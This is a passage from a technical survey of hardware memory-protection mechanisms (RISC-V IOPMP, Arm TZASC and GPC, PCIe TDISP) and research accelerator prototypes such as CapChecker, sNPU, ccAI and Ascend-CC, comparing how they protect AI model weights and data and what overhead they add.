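IOPMP, short for input/output physical memory protection, puts a similar check between devices and memory. In the design that Cunha and colleagues describe, a DMA read goes through these steps:

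1. The device sends an address and a requester ID, a number that identifies one device or a group of devices with the same rights.
2. The checker looks up the ID in a table of memory domains. A memory domain is a group of rules that belong together, such as those for one model's weights.
3. A second table shows which entries belong to each domain open to that requester.
4. The checker compares the address with those entries, each of which holds an address range and the permitted kinds of access.
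5. If an entry permits the read, the request continues to memory. Otherwise the device receives an error or meaningless data.

A draft appendix, *A3*, adds optional read and write permissions for each requester, so a storage device could write the weights to memory that the accelerator could only read.

The charter of RISC-V International's IOPMP task group gives control of the rules to "software in charge of security", which typically runs in machine mode. That software writes the tables through registers on the bus, and lock bits can freeze the tables. *RISC-V IOPMP*, an open circuit design by zero-day-labs built to the fifth draft of version 1.0, lists lock information in the tables as a mandatory feature.

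When software changes the rules while devices are running, the settings it has written may briefly differ from the ones the circuit is applying. The draft includes an optional way to hold back requests in the meantime, but Cunha and colleagues had not yet built it into their version.

The weakest part of IOPMP is the requester ID. The draft allows 65,535 IDs but does not define who assigns them or how they travel along the bus. zero-day-labs used a 4-bit field from Arm's bus standard, which allows only 16 values. As in Lampson's matrix, a device that forged another device's ID would gain that device's rights. The IDs identify hardware, not software, so an IOPMP cannot distinguish two customers' jobs on one accelerator unless the chip maker finds a way to give them separate IDs.

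IOPMP adds a small, variable delay to each access. In a test system, Cunha and colleagues measured three clock cycles at best, plus one for each further memory domain that the checker had to search, so a match in the eighth domain added ten cycles.

IOPMP is probably still a draft. zero-day-labs describe its specification as "still under development", and RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library* omits it while including the IOMMU and the privileged architecture, which includes PMP. The omission is weak evidence, since the library also lacks SPMP, which RISC-V International has ratified.

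Two competing RISC-V proposals define the label as well as the check. One of them, RISC-V Worlds, gives programs, cores and devices a world number, with up to 32 worlds in early versions and 128 in more recent ones. A separate component such as the root of trust sets the number for machine-mode firmware, or the manufacturer wires it in, so the firmware cannot choose its own. The separate component can also set up every checker at start-up and lock it. This comes closer to a separate policy owner than PMP or IOPMP, which usually leave the rules to machine-mode firmware. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal* lists an internal review of Worlds in January 2026.

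The other proposal, SmMTT, stores read, write and execute rights for every 4 KB block in a table in memory. A trusted monitor in machine mode manages the table, and Cunha and colleagues warn that a single fault in that monitor could undermine isolation across the whole system.

### TZASC and GPC: Arm's worlds

Arm's TrustZone divides a chip into a normal world, which runs the usual operating system and applications, and a secure world, which runs a small trusted operating system. Each memory request carries a bit that shows which world it comes from. The TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZASC) sits in front of main memory and holds a list of address regions with each world's access rights. If the normal operating system tries to read weights in a secure region, the controller blocks the read because the request carries the normal-world bit. One variant, the TZC-400, can also check the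 requester's ID number.

According to Cunha and colleagues, the secure world's operating system keeps full control of the TZASC region list and can reprogram it while the machine runs. An attacker who takes over that operating system can therefore override permissions for the whole chip. A lock would help only if firmware set it before starting that operating system. TZASC also cannot distinguish between privilege levels within the secure world, so it cannot protect one secure program from another.

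Commercial chips, including some from Renesas and STMicroelectronics, already use TZASC. Arm lets each chip maker allocate the ID numbers, and that allocation limits which components a rule can distinguish. On one STMicroelectronics chip, each device has a permanent ID. On some NXP processors, all the cores in a cluster share an ID, so no rule can treat those cores differently.

Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture adds a realm world, for virtual machines that the cloud operator's hypervisor cannot read, and a root world, for the most privileged firmware, called the monitor. *ACAI*, by Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, explains how the granule protection check (GPC) keeps the four worlds apart. A granule is the smallest block of memory that the check can describe, and a table in main memory records which world each granule belongs to. When a core reads a weight, the check compares the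 core's current world with the world recorded for the granule, so a hypervisor in the normal world cannot read a granule that belongs to the realm world. Arm's version of the IOMMU, the SMMU, applies the same check to devices.

The table belongs to the root world, so only the monitor can change it. Its entries have to be changeable because memory moves between worlds as customers come and go. When the operator starts a confidential virtual machine, the monitor reassigns its memory from the normal world to the realm world, and the chip discards any cached copies of the old entries. The monitor also sets the core's world when the core switches worlds. A compromised monitor could therefore falsify both the table entry and the core's world, which are the two values the chip compares.

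GPC does not separate customers from one another, because all confidential virtual machines run in the realm world. A trusted program there, the realm management monitor, keeps them apart with a further set of page tables. The SMMU has the same weakness as the IOMMU. The untrusted hypervisor normally programs the SMMU and, as Sridhara and colleagues point out, could let an attacker's device reach a victim's memory. Their design has to prevent this by other means.

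GPC is newer than TZASC. No processor supported the architecture when Sridhara and colleagues wrote their paper, so they tested on a simulator. According to the release history of the SMMU specification (Arm, 2025), Arm added support for the new worlds in January 2023 and for attaching devices to them in September 2023, with more additions in April 2025.

### TDISP: locking a device's settings

The mechanisms described so far control whether a request may reach memory, but they do not verify that the device making the request is the one the customer expects, or that its settings have stayed the same since the customer checked them. The PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe, proposed the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) to address both gaps.

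Wang and colleagues describe two managers that negotiate on behalf of the customer's confidential virtual machine. The TEE security manager is trusted software on the host. The device security manager is part of the accelerator and controls one or more interfaces that the host can assign to virtual machines. The managers communicate over an authenticated channel, and a separate PCIe feature called IDE encrypts the data on the link. Sridhara and colleagues note that an untrusted hypervisor can access the IDE keys in PCIe 5, so encryption alone would not be enough.

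An interface moves through four states:

1. **Unlocked.** The host's ordinary software sets up the interface, for example by choosing the addresses at which its registers appear. The customer does not have to trust this software.
2. **Locked configuration.** At the request of the host's security manager, the device's security manager checks the settings, freezes them and returns a random number. The interface does not yet handle confidential data.
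3. **Running.** The virtual machine examines the device's attestation and a report of the frozen settings. If it accepts them, the host's security manager starts the interface by sending back the random number, which ties the approval to that particular lock.
4. **Error.** If anyone alters a frozen setting, the device's security manager stops the interface from exposing confidential data. The interface has to return to the unlocked state before anyone can use it again, so the virtual machine must repeat its checks.

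Once the interface is running, the virtual machine might write to an accelerator register to start a job. The request crosses the link encrypted and marked as coming from a TEE, and the device refuses unmarked requests to its protected registers. In the other direction, the accelerator's DMA requests still go through the host's IOMMU, so trusted software has to control the IOMMU tables for this traffic.

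The host's security manager can end the TDISP lock at any time, whereas a PMP lock lasts until a reset. A hostile hypervisor can probably interrupt the job by changing a setting to force an error, but it cannot change the settings unnoticed. TDISP also depends on the device's security manager, which may itself run on updatable firmware, and it lets the manufacturer decide how the accelerator separates jobs internally. Arm, AMD and Intel all have designs that use TDISP.

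### Granularity, and a warning about firmware

Wang and colleagues compared TZASC, GPC and PMP with ordinary page-table address translation. They did not include IOPMP. TDISP does not define memory regions of its own.

| | TZASC | GPC | PMP | Page tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest region | 32 KB | 4 KB | 4 bytes | 4 KB |
| Number of regions | Limited | Not limited | Limited | Not limited |
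| Separate read and write rights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate execute right | No | No | Yes | Yes |

PMP looks like the most precise of the three, but chip makers may choose a larger minimum region size. Microchip's *PMPCFG Bit Fields* documents a chip on which hardwired address bits force a minimum of 4 KB. Products can also support far fewer rules than the specification allows. Lattice Semiconductor's *RISC-V AXI4 I/O Physical Memory Protection (IOPMP) IP Core* describes a core with at most four IOPMP entries.

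Based on this comparison, Wang and colleagues warn designers not to rely too heavily on what they call firmware-based access control. Their main reason is that the rules are too coarse, so the warning is not primarily an argument for fixed circuits. The memory management units in commercial accelerators need many small regions with separate rights, and a design that relied on TZASC, GPC or PMP alone could stop the accelerator from working properly. Researchers therefore use page tables controlled by a trusted hypervisor or a confidential virtual machine.

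The label "firmware-based" covers both a checking circuit and the firmware that configures it, and the two fail in different ways. In PMP, a circuit in the core compares addresses against entries written by machine-mode firmware. Better firmware cannot remove the circuit's limit of 64 entries, nor can any firmware make GPC distinguish reads from writes. A more precise circuit would not help if attackers took over the firmware that writes the rules.

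The warning about coarse rules is therefore weak evidence of whether firmware is safe from tampering. Cunha and colleagues' account of how secure-world code can reprogram TZASC is more relevant to that question. Wang and colleagues do recommend that cloud providers using commercial accelerators build protection into the host's trusted software and firmware, partly because it is easy to upgrade with software patches.

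### One rule for a 140 GB model

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, occupies 140 GB, or about 34.2 million granules of 4 KB (4,096 bytes). Suppose the policy is that the inference code may read the weights and the host may not. Suppose also that the weights are in memory shared by the processor and the accelerator, because PMP and GPC do not check an accelerator's accesses to its own separate memory.

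PMP can describe the whole 140 GB model as one address range. The simplest kind of range has a size that is a power of two, but 137 GB is too small and the next size up, 275 GB, would cover a lot of unrelated memory. PMP can instead use the address registers of two neighbouring entries as the bottom and top of the range. On a 64-bit processor each entry takes 9 bytes, so the rule takes 18 bytes on each core.

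A PMP entry applies to whatever runs on its core, and basic PMP does not distinguish the operating system from an application. If the host and the inference code take turns on one core, machine-mode firmware has to rewrite the entry at each switch, so it cannot lock the entry. If they run on separate cores, firmware can lock a read-only entry for the weights on the inference cores and a no-access entry on the host's cores. Until a reset, neither side can change these entries, and nobody can update the weights from those cores.

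The accelerator needs its own rule because PMP does not cover it. With IOPMP, firmware would put a read-only entry for the range in a memory domain and give only the accelerator's requester ID access to that domain. Firmware must also keep the host from reading the weights through the accelerator, for example by commanding it to copy them to an unprotected buffer.

A per-granule table can also store this policy. A GPC table would exclude the host by marking all 34.2 million granules as belonging to the realm world, where the inference code runs. Two bits per granule are enough to record one of four worlds, which gives a table of 8.5 MB. Four bits would leave room for values such as "no access" and give a table of 17 MB, about 0.012 per cent of the size of the model.

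The GPC table keeps the host out, but it also lets the inference code write to the weights, because GPC does not separate reading from writing. The realm's page tables therefore have to make the weights read-only. At 8 bytes per 4 KB page, those tables take another 273 MB, but with 2 MB pages they take only about half a megabyte.

An SmMTT-style table holds read, write and execute bits for each granule. It would express both halves of the rule and take 12.8 MB for each party that needs its own full set of rights.

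| | PMP range | GPC table | SmMTT-style table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 18 bytes per core | 8.5 to 17 MB | 12.8 MB for each full set of rights |
| Location | Registers in the core | Main memory | Main memory |
| Inference code limited to reading | Yes | Only with page tables as well | Yes |
| Model scattered in 2 MB blocks | At most 64 separate blocks | Any number | Any number |
| Withdrawing one 4 KB page | Needs further entries | One change | One change |
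| Freezing the rule | Lock bit, until reset | The monitor can still edit it | The monitor can still edit it |

The range rule works well when one model fills a single stretch of memory and stays there. If the operating system scattered the model in 2 MB blocks, PMP would need to list almost 67,000 of them, far more than it can. The tables can easily cover that many blocks, but the chip has to fetch their entries from memory unless they are already cached. Cunha and colleagues left SmMTT's device checker out of their tests because these lookups make the delay unpredictable. That matters in a car's control system, but less for a server that reads weights in long sequences, since one cached entry can serve many reads.

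A designer could combine the two forms, using a locked range to keep the host out of the whole area that holds weights and an editable table to arrange the memory inside it. An error in the table could then expose one customer's model to another customer, but not to the host.

### Rules for AI that none of them expresses well

All the memory mechanisms attach rights to addresses, but the owner of a model wants to attach them to data. During inference, a server constantly creates and discards cached values for different customers, so a block of memory that held one customer's conversation may hold another's a moment later. A range rule cannot track these changes, and a per-granule table can do so only if trusted software erases the old contents and then updates the table at each change.

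The mechanisms only partly help with the confinement problem. An IOPMP can let the accelerator's arithmetic unit read the weights while blocking its copy engine, if the manufacturer gives them separate IDs. It cannot distinguish between using and copying the weights within one program. None of the mechanisms counts bytes, so a policy owner cannot use them to limit how much data leaves the chip in an hour.

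Access rights in AI work also change in a fixed order, as when a finished model becomes read-only. PMP can handle that one change, since firmware can load the weights and then lock them. TDISP has a sequence of states, but those states apply to the device's settings, not the data. No mechanism can express a rule such as "writable until the final checkpoint, then read-only until two named parties agree otherwise". Trusted software has to carry out such a sequence, and the hardware enforces each step separately.

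The model's owner cannot write access rules directly. With PMP, IOPMP, TZASC and GPC, privileged software on the machine sets the rules, and the chip maker or cloud operator usually supplies that software. TDISP lets the customer's virtual machine refuse a device, but not set the device's internal permissions. The owner can prevent a job from starting by withholding the decryption key until attestation succeeds, but has no control over later changes unless the attested software requests approval for them.

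In a large training job, a rule such as "gradients may go only to accelerators in the same job" also needs labels that mean the same thing on thousands of machines. Requester IDs and world numbers have meaning only within one chip, and TDISP connects a device to a virtual machine on its own host. Accelerators often exchange gradients over direct links that do not pass through the host, so neither the host's IOMMU nor its GPC table checks these transfers.

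## Prototype AI accelerators and their measured costs

The published specifications cover only parts of an AI server's access policy, so research groups have designed accelerators and add-on hardware that check more. Their prototypes give a rough idea of how much the extra checks reduce speed and increase chip area. The designs differ most in how much of the host their designers trust, which limits who can own the policy.

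### Control on the host, the accelerator or both

In their survey, Wang and colleagues sort 51 designs by where the protection is managed. In host-type designs, privileged software on the host's processor manages it, usually a small monitor or a trusted hypervisor. In accelerator-type designs, a controller on the accelerator itself, its circuit board or the bus does so. Mixed designs divide the work between the two sides.

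| | Host | Accelerator | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accelerator, as in most clouds | 5 | 26 | 3 | 34 |
| Accelerator on the processor's own chip, as in phones | 11 | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| All designs | 16 | 31 | 4 | 51 |

The 26 accelerator-type designs in the top row are weak support for fixed circuits, because the category includes designs in which an authenticated program on the accelerator does the checking, and several others rely on the GPU's command processor, which generally runs firmware. These designs all have a hardware boundary between the controller and the host, so host software cannot reach the controller by gaining a higher privilege level.

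Of the 51 designs, 42 rely on a TEE on the host's processor. According to Wang and colleagues, the other nine can do without one because a driver can allocate memory and schedule jobs without reading the data. The host can therefore handle encrypted weights and prompts but read only addresses, page tables and register values.

The survey covers only designs that use a TEE mechanism, found by screening the first 200 of more than 20,000 search results and following citations. It therefore leaves out some access-control work, including one of the prototypes below. Most of the designs, 43 in all, support a single type of accelerator. Only 12 of the 51 research teams or companies released their source code, so outsiders can't easily repeat most of the measurements or look for flaws in the designs.

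### CapChecker, for a host that the owner trusts

Programs find their data through pointers, which are stored addresses. On an ordinary processor a pointer is just a number, so a bug or an attacker can change it to point somewhere else. CHERI, an extension to processor designs, replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability combines an address with the range of memory it may reach and the kinds of access permitted. A hidden tag bit marks each capability as genuine, and programs can narrow a capability's rights but never widen them.

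Existing accelerators do not use capabilities. An accelerator with DMA could read past the end of its own buffers, or overwrite a capability in main memory with a forged one that gives a program on the processor extra rights. Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, address both problems with CapChecker, a circuit between the accelerator and memory. It works as follows:

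1. A program asks the driver to start a task, and the driver allocates the task's buffers.
2. The driver loads a capability for each buffer into CapChecker's table, over a connection that the accelerator cannot use.
3. For each memory request, CapChecker works out which task and buffer the request belongs to, finds the matching capability, and checks the address and the kind of access.
4. If the request is illegal, CapChecker blocks it and sets a flag. The driver then clears the task's buffers and reports the error.
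5. When the accelerator writes to memory, CapChecker clears the tag bit at that location, so the accelerator cannot create a valid capability.

An IOMMU usually works in pages of 4 KB, so a task that may read a prompt could also read anything else that shares the page. CapChecker can stop the task at the last byte of the prompt. It can tell a task's buffers apart if each has its own connection to the accelerator's memory interface. If they all share one connection, the driver has to put a buffer number in the top eight bits of each address, and a task that miscalculates an address could change that number. The task could then reach another of its own buffers, but not another task's, because the wiring identifies the task.

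The host's operating system and driver control the policy, and Cheng and colleagues assume that both are trustworthy. CapChecker therefore separates the accelerator's code from the policy but gives no protection against a hostile host administrator. This might suit a laboratory whose main worry is the code running on its accelerators, whether a contractor or an AI model wrote it, but it would not protect a cloud customer who distrusts the operator.

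Cheng and colleagues tested CapChecker with accelerators that a design tool generated from 19 small programs, including encryption, sorting, matrix multiplication and a neural-network training step. They counted clock cycles in a simulator and estimated chip area by mapping the design to an FPGA. On average the programs ran 1.4 per cent slower, and most slowed by less than 5 per cent. The largest slowdown was 30 per cent, from 3,863 to 5,020 cycles, probably because the program was so short that the fixed time for setting up the capabilities made up a large share of the total. With a 256-entry table, CapChecker increased circuit area by about 15 per cent.

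The number of table entries depends on how many buffers a task uses, not their size, which suits AI work. A 64 MB weight matrix needs one capability, compared with 16,384 entries in an IOMMU that uses 4 KB pages, though larger pages reduce the difference. But the largest buffer in the tests was about 65 KB, and the design excludes GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) because they manage their own memory while running. Side channels and physical attacks are also outside its scope. The software ran without a full operating system, so the driver has not yet arbitrated between real users.

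### sNPU, for a small monitor on the host

In a phone, the accelerator is often a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip component specialised for neural networks that shares main memory with the processor. Trusting the whole operating system is riskier on a phone because the owner can install hostile software. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design that trusts only the hardware, the most privileged firmware and the software in a secure world like TrustZone's. The design treats the ordinary operating system, the NPU driver, the compiler and other jobs on the NPU as potentially hostile.

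Phone makers already use an IOMMU to restrict an NPU, but this slows the NPU down. The IOMMU checks data in small packets, such as 64 bytes, and caches a few recent address translations. A neural network alternates between its input, weights and output, which keeps pushing useful translations out of the cache.

sNPU takes advantage of the fact that each calculation uses only a few contiguous blocks, or tiles, of data. Registers inside the NPU hold the location of each tile and the permissions for larger regions of memory. The NPU checks a request once, before splitting it into packets. For a 16 KB tile this means one check where an IOMMU would make 256.

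The IOMMU slowed the test programs by up to nearly 20 per cent with four cached translations, and still by nearly 10 per cent with 32. sNPU's registers caused no measurable slowdown. These results are the basis for the claim that sNPU cuts the overhead of checking "from up to 20 per cent to 0 per cent". The claim compares one circuit with another, so it is little evidence of whether circuits are faster than firmware. The gain comes from a simpler check that suits the regular way neural networks read memory.

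Main memory is only part of what an NPU must protect. Each core also has a scratchpad, a small, fast memory that holds weights and intermediate results, and another job on the same chip might read what a previous job left there. sNPU adds a bit to each line of the scratchpad to mark it as secure or normal:

- In a core's private scratchpad, a core can read only lines whose bit matches its own. It can write to any line, and the line then takes the core's bit. A normal job can therefore destroy leftover secrets but not read them.
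- In a scratchpad that several cores share, normal cores can neither read nor write secure lines. A secure core marks as secure any line it uses, and only a special instruction can change the line back.

The alternative, saving and clearing the scratchpad each time the NPU changes jobs, slowed the programs by about 25 per cent when the NPU could switch after every tile. sNPU also marks messages between cores, and a core refuses messages from a core with a different mark. Before a secure job starts, trusted software checks that the driver has assigned it the right arrangement of cores. If a job expects a square of four cores and the driver assigns a row of four, some of the job's data could pass through cores it was not meant to use.

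The policy owner is the NPU Monitor, trusted software that runs in the secure world and sets the registers and bits with instructions unavailable to ordinary software. Circuits perform the checks, but the Monitor can change the rules at any time. It has 12,854 lines of code, mostly cryptography, compared with 631,063 in one open-source NPU driver. This makes the Monitor much easier to inspect, though whoever signs the phone's secure software can still change it. The hardware distinguishes only the secure world from the normal one, so the Monitor has to keep two customers' secure jobs apart in software.

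Feng and colleagues tested the design in a cycle-exact simulator running on FPGAs, using five inference models mainly for images and one language model, BERT, which is tiny by current standards. The added circuits used less than 1 per cent of the hardware resources. The measurements exclude the time needed to copy a job into secure memory and decrypt the model, on the grounds that a phone can do this in advance. This is reasonable for a phone that uses the same model all day, but less so for a server that keeps switching between customers' models. Like CapChecker, sNPU does not cover side channels or physical attacks.

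### ccAI, a filter on the bus

Many accelerators in use have no protection circuits for confidential computing, and their owners can't add any. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) puts the protection in a separate controller between the accelerator and the host's PCIe bus. The controller works with different brands of accelerator because they all use the same packet format on the bus. ccAI is one of the 26 accelerator-type designs for separate accelerators in the survey, which has the same first author.

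The attacker may control the host's operating system and hypervisor and may tamper with traffic on the bus. The customer's program and the accelerator's driver run inside a confidential virtual machine, along with a small added program, the Adaptor, that encrypts outgoing data. The controller decrypts this data and passes it to the accelerator, then encrypts the results before sending them back. Neither the accelerator nor its driver needs modification.

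Every packet has a header that gives its type, its sender, its destination and the address it concerns. The controller first looks up the header in a table of permitted senders and packet types, then uses a more detailed table to choose one of four actions:

- It blocks packets from unauthorised software or devices.
- It encrypts or decrypts sensitive data, such as prompts and weights, and checks that nobody has altered it.
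- It checks the integrity of commands and ordinary program code, which don't need to be secret. It also checks critical settings, such as the register that tells the accelerator where its page table is.
- It passes harmless packets, such as interrupt signals, without further checks.

ccAI comes closer than the other prototypes to giving the customer ownership of the policy. An authorised user changes the rules through the Adaptor, and the rules travel encrypted, so the host cannot insert its own. Like the rules in the published specifications, though, these attach to addresses and not to the data itself. The customer also has to trust the processor maker's protection for the virtual machine.

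The checks run in the circuits of an FPGA, and a root of trust on a small embedded processor verifies the FPGA's configuration file at start-up. As with El-Hadedy's gate, anyone who could get a false file past that verification could change the filter. Comparing packet headers takes only about 5 per cent of the controller's logic, while the circuits that encrypt and process data to protect it on an exposed bus take 80 per cent.

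Data travels unencrypted between the controller and the accelerator. Wang, Tang and colleagues therefore propose sealing both in a case with pressure and temperature sensors, so that a remote customer can detect physical tampering. After each job, the controller resets the accelerator to clear its memory. The design assumes that the accelerator's firmware is trustworthy, and it does not cover side channels or denial-of-service attacks.

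The tests used three NVIDIA GPUs, an Enflame GPU and a Tenstorrent NPU, all real hardware. ccAI's reported overhead was 0.05 to 5.67 per cent on language models of up to 83 billion weights, some heavily compressed. In one test with a 512-token prompt (a token is a word or part of a word), the time to the first token of the answer rose by 6.13 per cent, slightly above that range. Overhead was generally higher for larger batches than for single requests.

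These figures depend heavily on how the engineers handled traffic with the controller. An earlier version exchanged many small messages with it and took roughly eight to ten times as long to answer. Batching the messages, using the processor's built-in encryption instructions and spreading the encryption over several cores removed nearly all of this delay.

The prototype pairs one controller with one accelerator in one virtual machine. Supporting several customers on one accelerator, or several accelerators with one controller, remains a proposal. The tests covered only inference.

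### Ascend-CC and GuardAIn, with no trust in the host

In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) remove the entire host from the trusted computing base. They argue that a TEE on the host adds to what a customer must trust, and that attackers have found side channels in such TEEs. Their design uses a Huawei Ascend 910A, a data-centre NPU with its own memory. They assume that the cloud provider may control everything on the host, including the hypervisor and the driver, and that the model's owner and the data's owner distrust each other as well as the provider.

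An inference job runs in these steps:

1. When the NPU starts, its root of trust measures the firmware, which the manufacturer must have signed. Both owners can check the result before setting up separate encrypted channels to the NPU.
2. The owners send the encrypted model and data through the host, which cannot read either.
3. The NPU removes the host's DMA access to the memory that will hold the model, the data and the working values.
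4. Only then does the NPU decrypt the model and data.
5. The NPU checks the list of tasks that the host has prepared and runs them.
6. It encrypts the results and then gives the host access to the memory that holds them.

The third step must come before the fourth, because if the NPU decrypted the weights first, the host could copy them before losing access. The design doesn't try to prevent the host from stopping the job or refusing to relay data.

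The trusted computing base excludes the host but is not small. It includes the minimal Linux kernel that starts on the NPU's control processor, the firmware there that manages the link to the host, other firmware that works with a dedicated circuit to schedule tasks, and the maker that signs all this code. A hardware circuit similar to an IOMMU blocks the host's DMA, but firmware decides when to remove and restore access. Dhar and colleagues built the whole prototype by changing firmware on an existing chip, so it is good evidence for separating the policy from the host but rather poor evidence for fixed circuits.

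This design divides ownership of the policy. The manufacturer's firmware sets the rules for memory, the model's owner supplies the model and its programs, and the data's owner decides whether to send data. The cloud provider's software prepares the tasks but cannot approve them.

*GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2025) evidently describes a later version of the same design on the same chip, with identical inference figures, so the two papers count as one prototype. The inference pass slowed by 0.91 per cent for a language model with 125 million weights and by 0.028 per cent for one with 8 billion, both with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. The larger model probably slows less because it does much more computation between the encryption at the start and the encryption at the end. *GUARDAIN* also reports training tests, in which a language model with 162 million weights slowed by 0.16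 per cent and an image model by less.

The NPU serves one customer at a time. Dhar and colleagues justify this by the size of language models. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights takes 147 GB at 16 bits per weight, more than any single accelerator in their comparison could hold, so there would be no spare memory for a second customer. Feng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for sNPU, because most of the programs they examined used less than half of the computing power of a TPU core. They disagree partly because large language models fill the memory, while the older and smaller models that Feng and colleagues measured leave arithmetic units idle. A cloud provider that serves many small models would probably want to share its accelerators, which the single-customer design does not allow. The 2025 paper accepts this as a limitation.

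### Permitted tasks that leak data together

Even with no access to the NPU's memory, the host could try to steal the weights through the instructions it gives the NPU. To run a model on a modern accelerator, software on the host breaks the model into tasks, such as matrix multiplications and memory copies, and writes them to a buffer on the accelerator. A scheduler reads the buffer in order and sends each task to a processing unit.

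Dhar and colleagues use a single matrix multiplication as an example. One task copies two matrices into the NPU, a second multiplies them, and a third copies the result back to the host. If the first matrix holds secret weights, a hostile host could add a fourth task that copies it out. The host could also steal the weights without adding a task, by replacing the result's address in the third task with the address of the weights.

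A check that considered each task separately would probably allow both attacks, because every job needs to copy data to the host and the program that does the copying is genuine. The leak occurs when the copy uses a particular address at a particular point in the job.

For this reason, the NPU attests the tasks and the programs they use before the model starts. A fingerprint of the complete, ordered task list changes if anyone adds, removes or reorders a task, or changes an address that the fingerprint covers. Fingerprinting each task separately would not reveal an extra copy of a genuine task. Dhar and colleagues compared their design with 13 others and found that only theirs attests a model's tasks in this way. Graviton, a GPU design from 2018, attests tasks individually.

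The check best suits graph mode, in which the host prepares the entire model in advance. In eager mode, which is common during research, the host sends each task as soon as the previous results allow it, so no complete list exists when the job begins. A checker would have to judge each new task against the ones already approved, which is harder. The owner also has to approve the list, and must approve it again if a new compiler version arranges the same model differently, because the tasks will no longer match the approved fingerprint.

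ccAI deals with the same attack differently. Its driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so the customer's own software prepares the tasks, and the controller rejects commands that the host has altered or inserted. That removes the need to compare task lists, but the driver becomes part of what the customer has to trust. A fault in the driver could let an attacker prepare a harmful sequence that carries all the right signatures.

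Neither approach solves the confinement problem, because an approved list of tasks can itself reveal secrets. In the example above, a data owner could supply the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one, as the second input. The output would then be an exact copy of the weights, even though the tasks had not changed. This would not work so simply on real models, which have many layers with other operations between them, but a fingerprint can only show that the list is the one somebody approved.

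### Comparing the overhead figures

The percentages are not a ranking, because each team compared its design with a different starting point.

| Prototype | Policy owner | What makes the check | Compared with | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapChecker | Host's operating system and driver | Circuits | The same small accelerators without CapChecker | 1.4% more time on average, about 15% more area |
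| sNPU | Monitor in the host's secure world | Circuits | An unprotected NPU | No measurable slowdown, under 1% more hardware |
| ccAI | Customer, through a confidential virtual machine | FPGA circuits | The same accelerators without ccAI | 0.05% to 6.13% more time |
| Ascend-CC and GuardAIn | Chip maker for memory rules, model owner for the model | Firmware, with a circuit that blocks DMA | The same NPU without the protection | 0.028% to 0.91% in inference, up to 0.16% in training |

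The protections also differ. ccAI encrypts every sensitive transfer on the bus, while sNPU has no separate bus to protect and encrypts nothing in its timed tests. CapChecker's 1.4 per cent overhead comes from checks on individual buffers, which none of the other designs provides.

Low overhead also doesn't show that a check is in the right place. The firmware-based prototype has some of the lowest figures in the table, which weakens any claim that checks must run in circuits for speed, at least when firmware acts only at the start and end of a job. Firmware would be far too slow to examine each 64-byte packet, and all of the designs leave checks on every memory access to circuits.

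### Production chips and large training runs

A cycle-exact simulation can count the extra clock cycles that a check adds and confirm that the logic works for the programs tested, but it cannot show that the check will fit into the clock period of a manufactured chip. Engineers may have to add a cycle of delay, lower the clock speed or redesign the check, and they find out only when they lay out the real circuit. FPGA measurements of area are also hard to apply to manufactured chips, because an FPGA builds circuits from general-purpose blocks that do not correspond neatly to areas of silicon. CapChecker's 15 per cent is especially hard to apply to a large AI chip. The percentage would probably be much smaller there, because CapChecker's table grows with the number of buffers and not with the size of the accelerator.

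Faster memory, however, may increase the overhead. Feng and colleagues simulated main memory that delivers 16 GB per second, whereas current data-centre accelerators have memory more than a hundred times as fast. Cheng and colleagues saw signs that CapChecker's relative overhead fell as more tasks competed for limited memory bandwidth, since a slightly longer check adds little delay when a task is already waiting for data. On a chip with much faster memory, the same check could slow tasks more. sNPU should be affected less because it makes a single check for each large request, but nobody has measured it at that speed.

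The ccAI and Ascend results come from real accelerators and are much better evidence for inference on similar machines than for training. In inference, a 2,000-token prompt occupies a few kilobytes, and the weights need to cross the bus only once for many requests. When several copies of a 70-billion-weight model train together, each copy produces about 140 GB of gradients per step, at 16 bits per weight, and has to combine them with the other copies' gradients. Encryption would slow this exchange if the encryption circuits were slower than the links.

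ccAI's controller could not check gradients that travel over direct links between accelerators. Wang, Tang and colleagues suggest that the controller could support other connectors if their data format were public and each unit of data had a readable header. The makers of proprietary links may not agree to that. The largest language model in the GuardAIn training tests had 162 million weights, and a trillion-weight model is about 6,000 times as large and needs many accelerators. An overhead of 0.16 per cent on the small model is therefore almost no guide to the cost of protecting the large one.

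Timing tests also don't measure how well the protection resists attack. Wang, Tang and colleagues list attacks on ccAI and explain why each should fail. Cheng and colleagues do the same with a public catalogue of memory weaknesses. They also found that some of their test programs overran their buffers on certain inputs. Reasoning through a list of attacks is useful, but it can't reveal mistakes the designers didn't notice, which an independent team with the source code and several months might find.

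False alarms could also disrupt long training runs. When CapChecker refuses an access, the driver clears the task's buffers, which is the right response to an attack but needlessly discards data if the refusal was a mistake. A fault that wrongly stopped each accelerator once a year would almost certainly escape a test of short programs or single responses, but it would cause about 27 stoppages a day in a training run on 10,000 accelerators.

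## Protection in commercial AI chips

Customers can already rent AI chips with built-in confidential computing, mostly made by NVIDIA. *PipeLLM* (2024), a paper on speeding up encrypted transfers, identifies NVIDIA's H100 as the first commercial GPU with the feature. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, and the next two, Blackwell and Rubin, also have the feature. NVIDIA keeps most of the firmware and circuit design secret, so the evidence comes from its own documents, companies that sell confidential computing, and researchers who reverse-engineered parts of the H100.

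### What NVIDIA's confidential mode protects

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets the goals that the host cannot read or alter the customer's code and data, and that a probe on the PCIe or main-memory wiring cannot reveal them. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which requires a host processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV to isolate it from the hypervisor. The host assigns each whole GPU to one virtual machine, so two customers never share a GPU.

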